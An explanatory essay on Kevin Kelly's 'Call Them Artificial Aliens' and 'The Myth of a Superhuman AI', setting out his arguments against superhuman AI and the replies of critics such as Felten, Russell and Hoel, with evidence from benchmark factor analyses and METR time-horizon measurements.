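# Kevin Kelly's "Call Them Artificial Aliens" and his case against superhuman AI

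## From the 2015 Edge answer to the 2017 essay

In his short essay *Call Them Artificial Aliens* (2015), the American technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that thinking machines will be valuable chiefly because they will not think as people do. Two years later, in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he used the same idea to argue against the popular expectation that AI will soon become smarter than humans in every way and then take over.

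Kelly was the founding executive editor of the technology magazine *Wired* from 1992 to 1999. According to the *Biography* page on his website, he left the University of Rhode Island after one year, spent most of the 1970s photographing remote parts of Asia, and from 1984 edited the *Whole Earth Review*, a small journal that reported early on virtual reality and internet culture. He has no degree and says he is best known for his "radical optimism". He became a Christian in 1979 and has written about theology and technology, which is relevant to the religious comparisons in the 2017 essay.

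### The Edge question and its vocabulary

Kelly's 2015 essay answered a question from Edge, the online salon run by the literary agent John Brockman. From 1998 Brockman asked its members one question each January, as Long Now's *Edge Question 02015* (2015) explains, and in 2015 he asked what they thought about machines that think. Brockman gave his reasons in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), writing that the philosophers' quarrel of the 1980s over whether computers can "really" think had given way to a discussion of how to deal with the AIs people were building. He cited the physicist Stephen Hawking's recent warning that full AI could end the human race, and he took the word "superintelligence" from the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book of that name had come out in 2014. Brockman had already quoted Bostrom's question of whether artificial agents would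 save or destroy us when he introduced *The Myth of AI*, a sceptical piece by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that Edge had recently run. The 2015 question drew 186 replies, totalling about 131,500 words, including some from Bostrom and the founders of the AI company DeepMind. A book of the answers followed in October, which The Marginalian (2015) reviewed.

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means an AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, whereas a narrow AI does one kind, such as playing chess. Bostrom defines *superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The *intelligence explosion* is an account of how AGI might quickly lead to superintelligence. People build an AI slightly better than themselves at designing AIs, that AI designs a better one, and the process repeats, with each round taking less time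 than the last.

The *Singularity* is the point after which such progress would be too fast for anyone to foresee what comes next. Mathematicians use the word for a place where a function breaks down, usually by going to infinity. Here the function is the rate of progress, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known person to predict the Singularity, expects it by 2045, and expects an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge put the Singularity before 2030, according to an archived encyclopedia article, *Technological singularity*. Kelly calls people who hold such views "Singularitans". In 2017 he argued against "superhuman AI", meaning an AI that is smarter than humans overall and not only at particular tasks.

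### The argument of "Call Them Artificial Aliens"

Kelly starts from the debatable premise that an accident of evolution left humans as the only sentient species on Earth. He thinks this has led them to suppose that intelligence is a single thing and that they have it. In his view, human intelligence is a "society of intelligences", a bundle of different abilities that fills only a small corner of the space of possible minds. People call their own thinking general-purpose because it solves more kinds of problems than any other mind they have met, but they have met very few. He predicts that as engineers build more minds, human thinking will turn out to be "only one species of thinking".

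He then points out that the AIs of 2014 could play chess, drive cars and describe photographs, tasks people once thought only humans could do, and that they did them in an unhuman way. His main example is Facebook's ability to pick out any one person's face from some three billion people online. Another is the self-driving car, whose advantage is that it does not drive like an easily distracted human. These examples support his thesis only weakly, because recognising faces is a human skill, even at a scale no human could match, and a driver who never gets distracted is a better driver of a familiar sort. Kelly comes closer to describing a difference in kind when he remarks that engineers were giving machines the statistical skill that people notoriously lack.

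Kelly writes that new ways of thinking are the source of innovation and wealth in a connected world, so inventing new types of mind will be more profitable in the end than putting cheap smartness into every product. He expects some traits of human thought to be as common among these minds as bilateral symmetry is among animals, but other traits will lie far outside anything evolution has produced. The new kinds of thinking need not be faster or deeper than human thinking, and some may be simpler. He considers it most important that the best machines will think "what we can't think".

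Kelly expects people to need these alien intelligences for science. He thinks quantum gravity, dark energy and dark matter will probably require other intelligences beside the human one, and that harder questions will require stranger ones. People may have to build intermediate minds to help design minds that they could not design alone. Some future problems may take hundreds of *species* of mind, just as many discoveries already take hundreds of human minds. Kelly expects people to have trouble accepting the results, and compares this to mathematicians' unease about proofs done by computer. He thinks people will have to learn how to deal with answers from an alien intelligence, as a new skill.

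Kelly brings in the title only at this point. Nobody can be certain that humanity will meet extraterrestrials in the next 200 years, but he is almost 100 percent certain that it will manufacture an alien intelligence in that time. He says meeting this intelligence will bring the same "benefits and challenges" as contact with beings from another planet and force people to ask what humans are for. His first answer is that humans are for inventing kinds of intelligence that biology could not evolve.

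In his 2015 answer, Kelly does not deny that machines could surpass people. His intermediate minds, which help to design minds beyond human reach, resemble the early stages of an intelligence explosion, though he keeps humans involved at each stage and makes no claim about speed. He says almost nothing about danger, even though Brockman had introduced the question with Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race. The closest he comes is to mention "challenges" to human roles, beliefs, goals and identity, but not to human survival.

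### What Kelly had already written

Little of this was new in 2015 to readers of Kelly's blog, The Technium, where he had been classifying imaginary minds for years. *A Taxonomy of Minds*, an undated post that was online by 2011, lists 29 ways a mind might be greater than or different from the human one, from a "super fast human mind" to a vast mind that communicates faster than light. He already assumed that "trade offs rule", so that a mind that is better in some dimensions is worse in others. A companion post, *The Landscape of Possible Intelligences*, compares kinds of mind to hills in a rugged landscape. A mind can climb to the top of its own hill and get stuck there, unable to cross to a higher one, so a powerful mind might still be unable to build its successor. Kelly wrote there that intelligence "grows in many dimensions", and also that nobody had any idea whether it had limits.

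Neither post rules out a machine smarter than a person. In *Thinkism*, published on 29 September 2008, Kelly doubted only that such a machine would bring sudden transformation. He wrote that nothing about the universe or the human mind seemed to prevent a machine as smart as us, and "probably (but not as surely)" one that was smarter. He bet that it would emerge on the internet through Google, very possibly long before 2045. He then imagined the world recognising such an AI on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and asked what would happen the next day. He answered "Not much", arguing that intelligence cannot solve problems without experiments and time. He called the belief that it can "thinkism". A long reply, *Think Twice* (2013), disputed his conclusion but acknowledged that he had not dismissed the Singularity out of hand.

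A few months later Edge asked what would change everything, and Kelly answered with *A New Kind of Mind* (2009). He described a cheap intelligence that would be everywhere, like electricity, including in vending machines, shoes and tax returns, and he expected it to grow out of the web rather than a single supercomputer. It "need not be super-human, or even human-like at all". The greatest benefit, he wrote, would come from a mind that thought differently from humans, "since we already have plenty of those around". These last two points became his 2015 thesis, though in 2009 he still ranked ubiquity above variety.

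By October 2014 he had reversed the order. His *Wired* article that month, "The Three Breakthroughs That Have Finally Unleashed AI on the World", mainly explains why AI had begun to work after sixty years of trying. Wladawsky-Berger (2014) summarizes the three causes: cheap parallel computing, large collections of data, and better algorithms, especially the layered neural networks of deep learning. Kelly forecast that within ten years 99 percent of the AI that people dealt with would consist of narrow, specialized systems. He also introduced the idea of AI as alien. In a passage reprinted by History of Information, he describes a lunch of dishes devised by IBM's Watson system, including a Swiss-Thai asparagus quiche that a human cook was unlikely to have thought of. He concluded that the "chief virtue of AIs" would be "their alien intelligence", and that their alienness would become more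 valuable than their speed or power. The Edge answer, which appeared less than three months later, expands this passage.

Kelly then put both into a book, *The Inevitable* (2016). Its second chapter, "Cognifying", reuses the three breakthroughs, which appear in an extract titled *Wired Magazine Co-Founder Talks Major Artificial Intelligence Breakthroughs* (2016). The chapter also repeats the Edge essay nearly word for word. Another extract, *Why we need to create AI that thinks in ways* (2017), shows two changes: Google's software searching Kelly's 130,000 snapshots replaces Facebook's three billion faces, and a version of the old catalogue of minds appears in the middle of the argument. In the *Taxonomy* post, Kelly had expected many of the new minds to be general intelligences, some of them superior to the human mind in many ways, but in the book he uses the examples to show "that all cognition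 is specialized".

### The essay of April 2017

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* appeared on 25 April 2017 in Backchannel, a technology publication at *Wired*. Kelly reposted the text on The Technium two days later. The essay circulated under two titles, and a copy made for a university course, *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), has both. Long Now, a foundation for long-term thinking that Kelly co-founded, described the essay as widely shared.

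Kelly wrote the 2017 essay in response to audiences who kept asking him after talks whether AIs would become so much smarter than people that they would take all the jobs and resources and leave humans to go extinct. He noted that Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates took the possibility seriously, and that nine leading experts on a recent conference panel had all called superhuman intelligence inevitable and not far away. He argued that the scenario rests on five assumptions that have no evidence to support them, and countered them with five claims of his own, which he called "heresies".

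| | Assumption Kelly attacks | Claim he puts in its place |
|---|---|---|
| First | AI is already getting smarter than humans, at an exponential rate. | Intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is meaningless. |
| Second | Developers will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like the human one. | Humans do not have general-purpose minds, and AIs will not have them either. |
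| Third | Engineers can make human intelligence in silicon. | Cost will constrain the emulation of human thinking in other materials. |
| Fourth | Intelligence can expand without limit. | The dimensions of intelligence are not infinite. |
| Fifth | An exploding superintelligence can solve most of humanity's problems. | Intelligence is only one factor in progress. |

Kelly's claims match the assumptions only loosely. Exponential growth, for instance, is the first assumption, but he does not address it until his fourth claim.

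Much of the text predates 2017. The comparison of AI to an alien comes from the *Wired* article and the Edge answer. Kelly again called thinking unlike humans a feature, not a bug, and wrote that AI's "alienness will be its chief asset". The second claim extends the Edge answer's remark that human thinking is not general, and borrows the rule of trade-offs from the *Taxonomy*. The catalogue of minds returns with 26 entries, including a mind that can create a greater mind that can create a yet greater one, "etc." This entry describes the intelligence explosion, so the essay lists as a possibility what it was written to call a myth. For the fifth claim, Kelly copied whole passages of *Thinkism* with light edits, including those on the ageing cell, the impossibility of producing nuclear fusion by reading alone, and the physicists who would learn nothing new without a collider. The third and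 fourth claims owe less to earlier work. He had doubted in the *Landscape* post that intelligence was the same thing as computation, but the detailed case about silicon is new. He had also once professed ignorance about the limits of intelligence, but now thought it reasonable to suppose that they exist.

Kelly also made more of the comparison with religion. The *Wired* article had only a passing joke about "a Singularitan rapture of superintelligence", but religion frames the whole 2017 essay. He likens believers in superhuman AI to the cargo cults of Micronesia, whose islands had their first contact with the outside world in the Second World War, when aircraft flew over and dropped food and goods. After the planes left, cults formed that prayed for their return. He suggests that people a century from now may look back on this period as the time when another set of believers began to wait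 for a delivery. Kelly argues that if the expectation of a takeover rests on five unsupported assumptions, it is closer to a religious belief than to a scientific one. The comparison therefore adds no evidence of its own, and anyone who rejects his case against the five assumptions has no reason to accept it.

The largest change is in the first claim. Kelly had long held that intelligence has many dimensions, but in the *Landscape* post he still wrote freely of minds "smarter" than their makers. He did not conclude until 2017 that the comparison itself makes no sense. His edits to *Thinkism* show this change. In 2008 he had written that there would be no instant discoveries on the day "a smarter-than-human AI appears"; when he copied the sentence, he changed the machine to "a so-called 'smarter-than-human' AI". He also changed "a super AI", which would ask questions that no human would ask,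 to an "alien-ish AI". But in the second extract from *The Inevitable*, published on 23 May 2017, four weeks after the essay, he still recommends listing the ways "that a machine might be smarter than us".

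## Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

Kelly argues that because intelligence has many dimensions, the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. His best-known critics grant the premise but deny that the conclusion follows.

### The ladder and the disk

In the text on The Technium, Kelly traces the idea of a single scale of intelligence to an old picture of evolution as a ladder, with fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals and humans at the top. He prefers a chart that David Hillis of the University of Texas devised from DNA data, a disk with the earliest life at the centre and every living species on the rim. Kelly counts cockroaches, ferns, bacteria and people as equally evolved because each comes from an unbroken three-billion-year chain of reproduction. He writes that there is no ladder of evolution, and likewise no ladder of intelligence. The analogy gives his argument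 little support, because being equally evolved is a matter of ancestry, and species with equally long ancestries can still be ranked on a single trait, as cheetahs and snails can on speed.

His evidence from zoology is better. He says scientists have found no way to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale by intelligence. He allows that the animals might share some general intelligence, but nobody can measure it. Squirrels can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which is far beyond a human, yet some of their other abilities are weak by human standards. Kelly thinks machines are uneven in the same way, since a calculator already beats people at arithmetic and a search engine beats them at memory. When a future system solves problems that people cannot, he would call it different rather than smarter.

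The list of animals shows only that nobody can rank *all* minds in a single order. Kelly's conclusion depends on the stronger claim that no two minds can be compared.

### Comparing minds skill by skill

The computer scientist Ed Felten objected that one mind could be more intelligent than another by being superior in every dimension. He made this point in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post written soon after Kelly's essay. His example was center field in baseball, which takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is far better at the job than Felten because they beat him at each of those skills.

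This relation is usually called *dominance*. One mind dominates another when it is at least as good at every skill and better at one or more. Dominance ranks some pairs of minds and leaves others unranked, so it fits Kelly's animal examples and still gives "smarter than humans" a clear meaning. Kelly relies on the idea when he predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if the thing he is denying has a meaning.

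Felten also pointed out that all five of Kelly's claims could be true and superintelligence could still exist, because it would only have to outperform people. He expected machines to overtake humans gradually, in more and more dimensions, rather than on a single date. A reader commented that everyone knows the component skills of a center fielder and can measure them, and asked whether anyone understands intelligence that well. Nobody does, which makes dominance hard to verify, but claims about it can still be meaningful.

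A bigger problem with dominance is that a machine would fail the test if it lost to people at one trivial skill. Suppose there are three skills, and a human scores (5, 5, 5) while a machine scores (9, 8, 3). Neither dominates the other, so an overall ranking depends on how much each skill counts. If the third skill has a weight of *w* and the first two split the rest equally, the machine's total is 8.5(1 − *w*) + 3*w*, or 8.5 − 5.5*w*. The human's total is 5 whatever the weights, so the machine ranks higher unless the third skill carries more than about 64 percent of the weight. That threshold is 60 percent if all the remaining weight goes to the second skill and 67 percent if it all goes to the first. The choice of weights is arbitrary, but if every possible set of weights counts equally, the machine comes out ahead in about 87 percent of them.

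The calculation assumes that a point in one skill is worth as much as a point in another. If a different test of the third skill put the gap between human and machine at ten points instead of two, the threshold would drop to about 26 percent, and the human would win with equal weights. Gregory Lewis raises this problem for AI in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026). Someone who gets six answers out of ten right is not 50 percent better at maths than someone who gets four, and the intervals on an index built like an IQ scale come from modelling assumptions. Dominance avoids this problem because it depends only on who is better at each skill, not by how much.

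Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought Felten's condition was stronger than necessary. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he wrote that a machine could exceed humans in all relevant dimensions, but that refuting Kelly does not require this "rather strong assumption." Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's argument, humans are therefore not smarter than chimpanzees, and "smarter than a chimpanzee" is meaningless. Russell called this cold comfort to the chimpanzees, who survive only because humans allow it.

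Felten requires the machine to be superior in every skill, while Russell requires it to be superior only in the skills that decide who prevails. Russell's reply is much harder for Kelly to answer, since Kelly admits that AIs will exceed people in many dimensions. But it also leaves more to prove, because the chimpanzee's case shows that a species can be at another's mercy without losing to it at everything, not which skills would decide a contest between people and machines. In the example above, the third skill might be like the chimpanzee's memory for digits, in which case the machine's low score hardly matters, or the other two skills might be useless without it, as they could be if it were the ability to get anything done in the physical world.

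*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a parody of this style of argument, appeared at the end of March 2017, less than four weeks before Kelly's essay. It gives seven arguments that machines can never become larger than humans, one of which is that "human-level largeness" has no meaning. Size does have several dimensions, such as height, weight and volume, but a bus is still larger than a person. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible*, the 2019 book that contains the chimpanzee passage, complained only that Russell had missed the chance to cite the parody. The parody is effective against the bare inference from "many dimensions" to "meaningless". It is less fair to Kelly's examples, because a bus exceeds a person on every ordinary measure of size, whereas squirrels and people each outperform the other at something.

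The most careful recent case on Kelly's side is *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, two philosophers at the University of California, Riverside. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they see no principled way to list and weigh the many possible goals and environments. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible model will give a very different score. They call AI "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others and sometimes makes errors that few humans would make. They would drop the sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence, and they consider a machine with uneven abilities much likelier than one that beats people at virtually everything.

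Yet Chilson and Schwitzgebel also write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This ranking is like the one in the worked example, which stays the same under nearly every choice of weights. Their argument is a good reason to distrust a precise intelligence score, but not to stop comparing minds. It also does not undermine Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest and so does not need a single scale.

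### How well one number describes AI models

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, as part of their case, that a single scale loses a great deal of information *to the extent that* different abilities correlate weakly. Researchers can check how strongly abilities correlate in language models by taking many models' scores on many benchmarks and calculating how much of the variation a single underlying factor explains. In tests of human intelligence, the share is typically 40 to 60 percent, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

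For AI models it is usually higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts it at 75 percent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found 79 percent on twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. The sample was 96 configurations from July 2026, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, and every pair of benchmarks correlated positively. The research organisation Epoch AI found a lower figure, about half, on a more varied set of tests (*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*). Epoch still considers the agreement good enough to publish a single capability index, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulty on one scale.

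There is some evidence of further dimensions. Krakauer reports that the main factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 percent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Krakauer concludes that AI is becoming "a society of minds", which is close to Kelly's description of human thought. But the 64 percent comes from only four models, and the share stayed above 90 percent when Krakauer pooled all the models. Zhu provides stronger evidence by hiding one economic benchmark at a time and predicting its scores from the other eleven. Three factors predicted the hidden scores slightly better than one did with the linear statistical methods that fitted best, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

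Why one factor explains so much is less clear. Later models tend to be better at everything, and Zhu found that release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the main factor. When Krakauer removed the trend over time from a set of five benchmarks, the factor's share fell from 90 percent to 77. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) suggests model size as another possible explanation. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Epoch also found a weak second factor, which it named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which scored well on tasks that involve acting as an agent and less well on vision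 and advanced maths. Epoch takes this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents.

Kelly's view fits better in the contingent world, where engineers build up separate modes of thought. Even there, we can usually say which of two language models is more capable. But the studies can't settle the comparison Kelly cares about, between humans and machines, because they rank models only against other models. People often find abstract visual puzzles easy and can't answer graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point about IQ tests, whose scores may correlate with broader abilities in humans but not in anything else. A score that summarizes the abilities of language models well may therefore be a poor way to compare a model with a human.

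### Whether a general mind must lose to specialists

Kelly's second claim is that no mind is general-purpose. Human intelligence, he writes, is a very specific kind that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He admits that engineers could build a mind like a Swiss-army knife, but says it would do many things passably and none very well. He concludes from his old rule of trade-offs that a do-everything mind will always lose to specialists.

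Kelly asserts the rule without arguing for it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel tried to supply the argument in a July 2017 essay, now revised on The Intrinsic Perspective. Hoel thinks believers in superintelligence treat intelligence as a scale from rocks to gods, when it is really adaptation to a niche. Unlike Kelly, he accepts that superintelligence can be defined, using Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of machine intelligence, which adds up an agent's performance on all possible problems and gives simpler problems more weight. But he claims that nobody can build it.

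For support Hoel turns to the *No Free Lunch theorem* of David Wolpert and William Macready. It concerns search. Take a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of possible scores. A problem is any function *f* that gives each candidate a score. A search algorithm tries candidates one at a time, never repeating one, and uses the scores so far to choose the next. Wolpert and Macready proved that for any two algorithms *a* and *b*, any number of tries *m* and any sequence of scores *d*,

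$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, b)$$

where the sum runs over every possible problem. Averaged over all problems, then, every algorithm is equally likely to produce any given run of scores, good or bad.

The theorem averages over all possible problems, including ones that never arise in the real world. If each of three boxes in a row may or may not hold a prize, there are eight possible arrangements. Opening the middle box first finds a prize in four of them, and so does opening the left box first. But if the prizes always come as a pair in neighbouring boxes, only two arrangements can occur, and the middle box has a prize in both, the left box in just one. The theorem requires this advantage to be offset over the other six arrangements, and it is, since starting in the middle succeeds in two of them and starting on the left in three, but those six never occur.

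Real problems are full of regularities of this kind, but most of the functions in Wolpert and Macready's average have no pattern. Averaged over all those functions, human thought does no better than blind guessing. Yet humans are still better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, as a reader of Hoel's essay remarked. The theorem doesn't rule out machines being better than humans in the same way.

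In an essay on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel concedes that the theorem covers all possibilities, regardless of how likely each one is. He therefore relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", that any gain in one ability brings a loss in another. He argues that no organism could be fitter than every other in every environment, since it would have to hunt better than orcas and also multiply faster than bacteria. He adds that neural networks trained on one task did badly on others, and that in a study by Julian Togelius no game-playing program did well across a range of computer games. The comparison with organisms sets the bar too high, because Hoel's impossible creature has to beat the best specialist in every environment, while a superhuman AI has to beat only humans, who are a single species with their own trade-offs.

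*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a long reply on the blog Hypermagical Ultraomnipotence, accepts that trade-offs exist but argues that human brains devote much of their resources to the demands of being an animal. Brains have to save energy, shed heat and fit through the birth canal. Neurons cannot shrink much further before random misfiring disrupts them. Evolution also selected people for getting along in groups, where being likeable can help more than being right. A machine built to understand and influence the world could avoid most of these constraints and put more of its resources into thinking. The blogger also notes that mental abilities mostly rise and fall together among humans, which is hard to reconcile with the principle that strength in one should mean weakness in another. And a machine might switch between styles of thought as the task required,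 so a trade-off need not be permanent.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes humans are near the limit of intelligence. It doesn't establish where the limit is, as the blogger admits, and engineers would have to work out how easily a machine could avoid those constraints. The reply also covers hardware, limits and growth, which belong to Kelly's other claims.

In a later, undated note on The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel kept the principle and still called true superintelligence impossible. But Hoel acknowledged that single agents now do very well at many tasks without the switching between separate modules that the essay had described, and expected to see human-equivalent "general" AI within Hoel's lifetime. Hoel thereby gave up most of Kelly's second claim. If one machine can match the breadth of a human mind, trade-offs can rule out a superhuman one only if people are already close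 to the best possible.

The recent history of AI also fits Kelly's rule badly. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else, as he would expect. But Epoch AI recounts how large language models trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text then overtook specialized systems on one language task after another. Epoch still counts some prominent specialists, such as the code-completion model in the programming tool Cursor and OpenAI's Codex series, but says that models that try to do everything dominate the field. The leaderboard in Zhu's study also tests the same models on science questions, coding and professional work. Dedicated programs may well keep their lead in some areas, such as Go or chess, but a general system can use them as tools. The blog reply made this point in 2017 against Hoel's suggestion that specialists would outcompete a generalist.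 It argued that specialists stop being rivals once the generalist makes better use of their results than people can.

Kelly's case is stronger on how machine ability is distributed across tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep an advantage in some areas as long as AIs are built differently from human brains, even if machines become very good at the kinds of task academics take pride in. A machine with that mix of abilities would fail Felten's test, but it could still pass Russell's if the tasks it did well were the ones that decide who prevails.

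## Hardware, limits, growth and the need for experiments

Kelly's remaining claims are about practical obstacles that would matter even if everyone agreed on what "smarter than humans" meant. He argues that silicon is the wrong material for humanlike thought, that intelligence has limits and is not growing exponentially, and that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for the results of experiments.

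### Whether humanlike thought needs humanlike tissue

People who expect engineers to build human minds in silicon often appeal to the *Church-Turing thesis*, which the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proposed in 1936. (Kelly dates it to 1950.) It holds that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules step by step. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Turing also proved that a single Turing machine can imitate any other whose description it is given. So if thinking is computation, a computer with enough memory can in principle imitate a brain.

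In the text on The Technium, Kelly accepts the principle but objects that no real computer has infinite memory or time. He writes that all thinking is equivalent only "if you ignore time", and that in the real world a late answer can be fatal. Two systems built on very different hardware will not be equivalent in real time. He concludes that equivalent thinking needs an equivalent *substrate*, the physical material a mind runs on, and that very humanlike thought needs "very human-like wet tissue". He thinks the body matters too, because the gut's nervous system is part of how people decide. Engineers might one day grow artificial brains from neurons, but he argues that the closer these came to human tissue, the more sense it would make to have a baby instead, which takes nine months.

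Kelly is right that speed matters, but an imitation needs only enough memory and time, not an infinite amount of either. *Think Twice*, Michael Anissimov's reply to Kelly, gives rough figures for how much is enough. A neuron fires about 200 times a second, a computer chip takes about two billion steps a second, and a brain has 85 to 100 billion neurons. Even if a chip needed only one step to imitate one firing, keeping up with a whole brain would take 17 to 20 trillion steps a second, or 8,500 to 10,000 chips. A realistic imitation would need many more steps per firing. So although a chip is ten million times faster than a single neuron, one chip is far too slow to keep up with a whole brain. But engineers can add chips, so this is an argument about cost, as the wording of Kelly's third claim suggests. It doesn't show that thinking like a human requires wet tissue, because a slow imitation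 of a brain would still think in the same way.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* grants that brains may always do humanlike reasoning more efficiently than silicon. But it argues that a dangerous machine doesn't need to copy a brain with all its noise and redundancy. The machine has to predict and influence the world, and the post argues that no known principle makes those computations too slow for silicon. Kelly's comparison with flight supports this reply. Inventors gave up on flapping wings and attached propellers to fixed ones, and the resulting aeroplanes, which do what Kelly calls "alien flying", fly faster and carry more than any bird.

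Language models are a harder case for Kelly, who predicted that large minds on dry silicon would be "unhuman-like". These models run on silicon, but they learn from human writing and now often reason at length in ordinary sentences before they answer. They have no neurons or gut, yet their writing is often hard to tell from human work. Time has also not been the obstacle Kelly expected, at least in programming. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. None of this shows that the models think as people do. Very different processes can produce similar sentences, and the odd errors that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe suggest that this is happening here. Kelly may well be right that silicon minds work differently inside,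 but he gives no reason to think that this difference keeps them below human performance.

### Whether the limit is near the human level

Kelly's fourth claim conflates three ideas, each with different evidence: that intelligence is finite, that its limit may be close to our own level, and that AI's abilities are not growing exponentially.

Kelly argues that since temperature, space, time and speed are all finite as far as science knows, it "stands to reason that reason itself is finite". Cosmologists do not know whether space is finite, but his conclusion is plausible enough, and the blogger accepts it. The argument does not show where the limit is, however. It could be far above human intelligence, just as the speed of light is about 24 million times that of the fastest human sprinter. Without naming Kelly, Russell lists the argument that no physical quantity can be infinite among those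 that "hardly merit refutation".

Kelly says little about where the limit on intelligence lies beyond asking, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" He grants that machines already beat people at arithmetic and memory, so humans are not at the maximum for those abilities. For thinking in general, Anissimov points to the constraints of nerve tissue. Signals travel along nerve fibres at no more than 75 metres a second, and neurons are so slow that a brain cannot quickly do anything that takes more than about 100 steps in sequence. The human brain also has about as many neurons as biologists would expect in a primate brain of its size, so it looks like an enlarged version of an ordinary design and not an upper limit. These facts are better evidence that faster and bigger hardware is possible than that such hardware would be much more intelligent. But they are some evidence that the limit is above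 human level, and Kelly offers no evidence for placing it at ours.

### What is doubling, and how fast

Kelly takes exponential growth to mean that AI "doubles in power on some regular interval". He wrote in 2017 that he could find no evidence of this by any measure of intelligence, and that only the resources people devoted to AI were growing exponentially. When he asked Kurzweil for evidence, Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, each needing exponentially more computation and complexity than the one before. Because engineers' capacity to supply these is also growing exponentially, he argued, the levels arrive at a steady rate.

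In the simplest version of this, every level costs twice as much as the last, so the level *L* that a quantity of resources *R* can reach is

$$L = \log_2 R$$

If resources double every year, *L* goes up by one every year. Kelly concluded that the effort was exploding while the output rose slowly, and called this "almost the opposite" of an intelligence explosion. This is a fair reading of Kurzweil, but it leaves out why Kurzweil was untroubled. Steady progress is enough to overtake people if few levels remain, and Kurzweil thought AI was only a few levels short of the human neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. He thought his date of 2029 still looked comfortable.

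METR has since produced the best-known measure of AI's output. Its staff time skilled people on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and then give the same tasks to AI agents. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed half the time. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, the fitted curve is

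$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The probability is one half when *t* equals *h*. This is an average, and success varies a good deal among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

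METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's revised figures for 2026, put the new pace at tenfold a year but included a forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. No slowdown had appeared by November 2026, when METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a doubling every 3.6 months, also tenfold a year, and a horizon of about one working week for recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

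The pace of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those times could more than double or halve the horizons. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best people, a possible bias that remains untested. Each doubling may not represent the same gain in ability, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

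METR's results are the kind of evidence Kelly asked for in 2017, but they did not exist then, because the series begins with models from 2019. They measure output rather than input, and the output has doubled at fairly regular and shortening intervals. Yet they also fit what Kurzweil told him. METR's curve depends on the logarithm of task length, and on a logarithmic scale every doubling is a step of the same size, so growth that is explosive in hours is steady when counted in steps. Epoch AI's capability index also has a scale of steps. It has no natural zero, so a score of 150 is not twice a score of 75, and the index can show faster or slower progress but never a doubling of intelligence.

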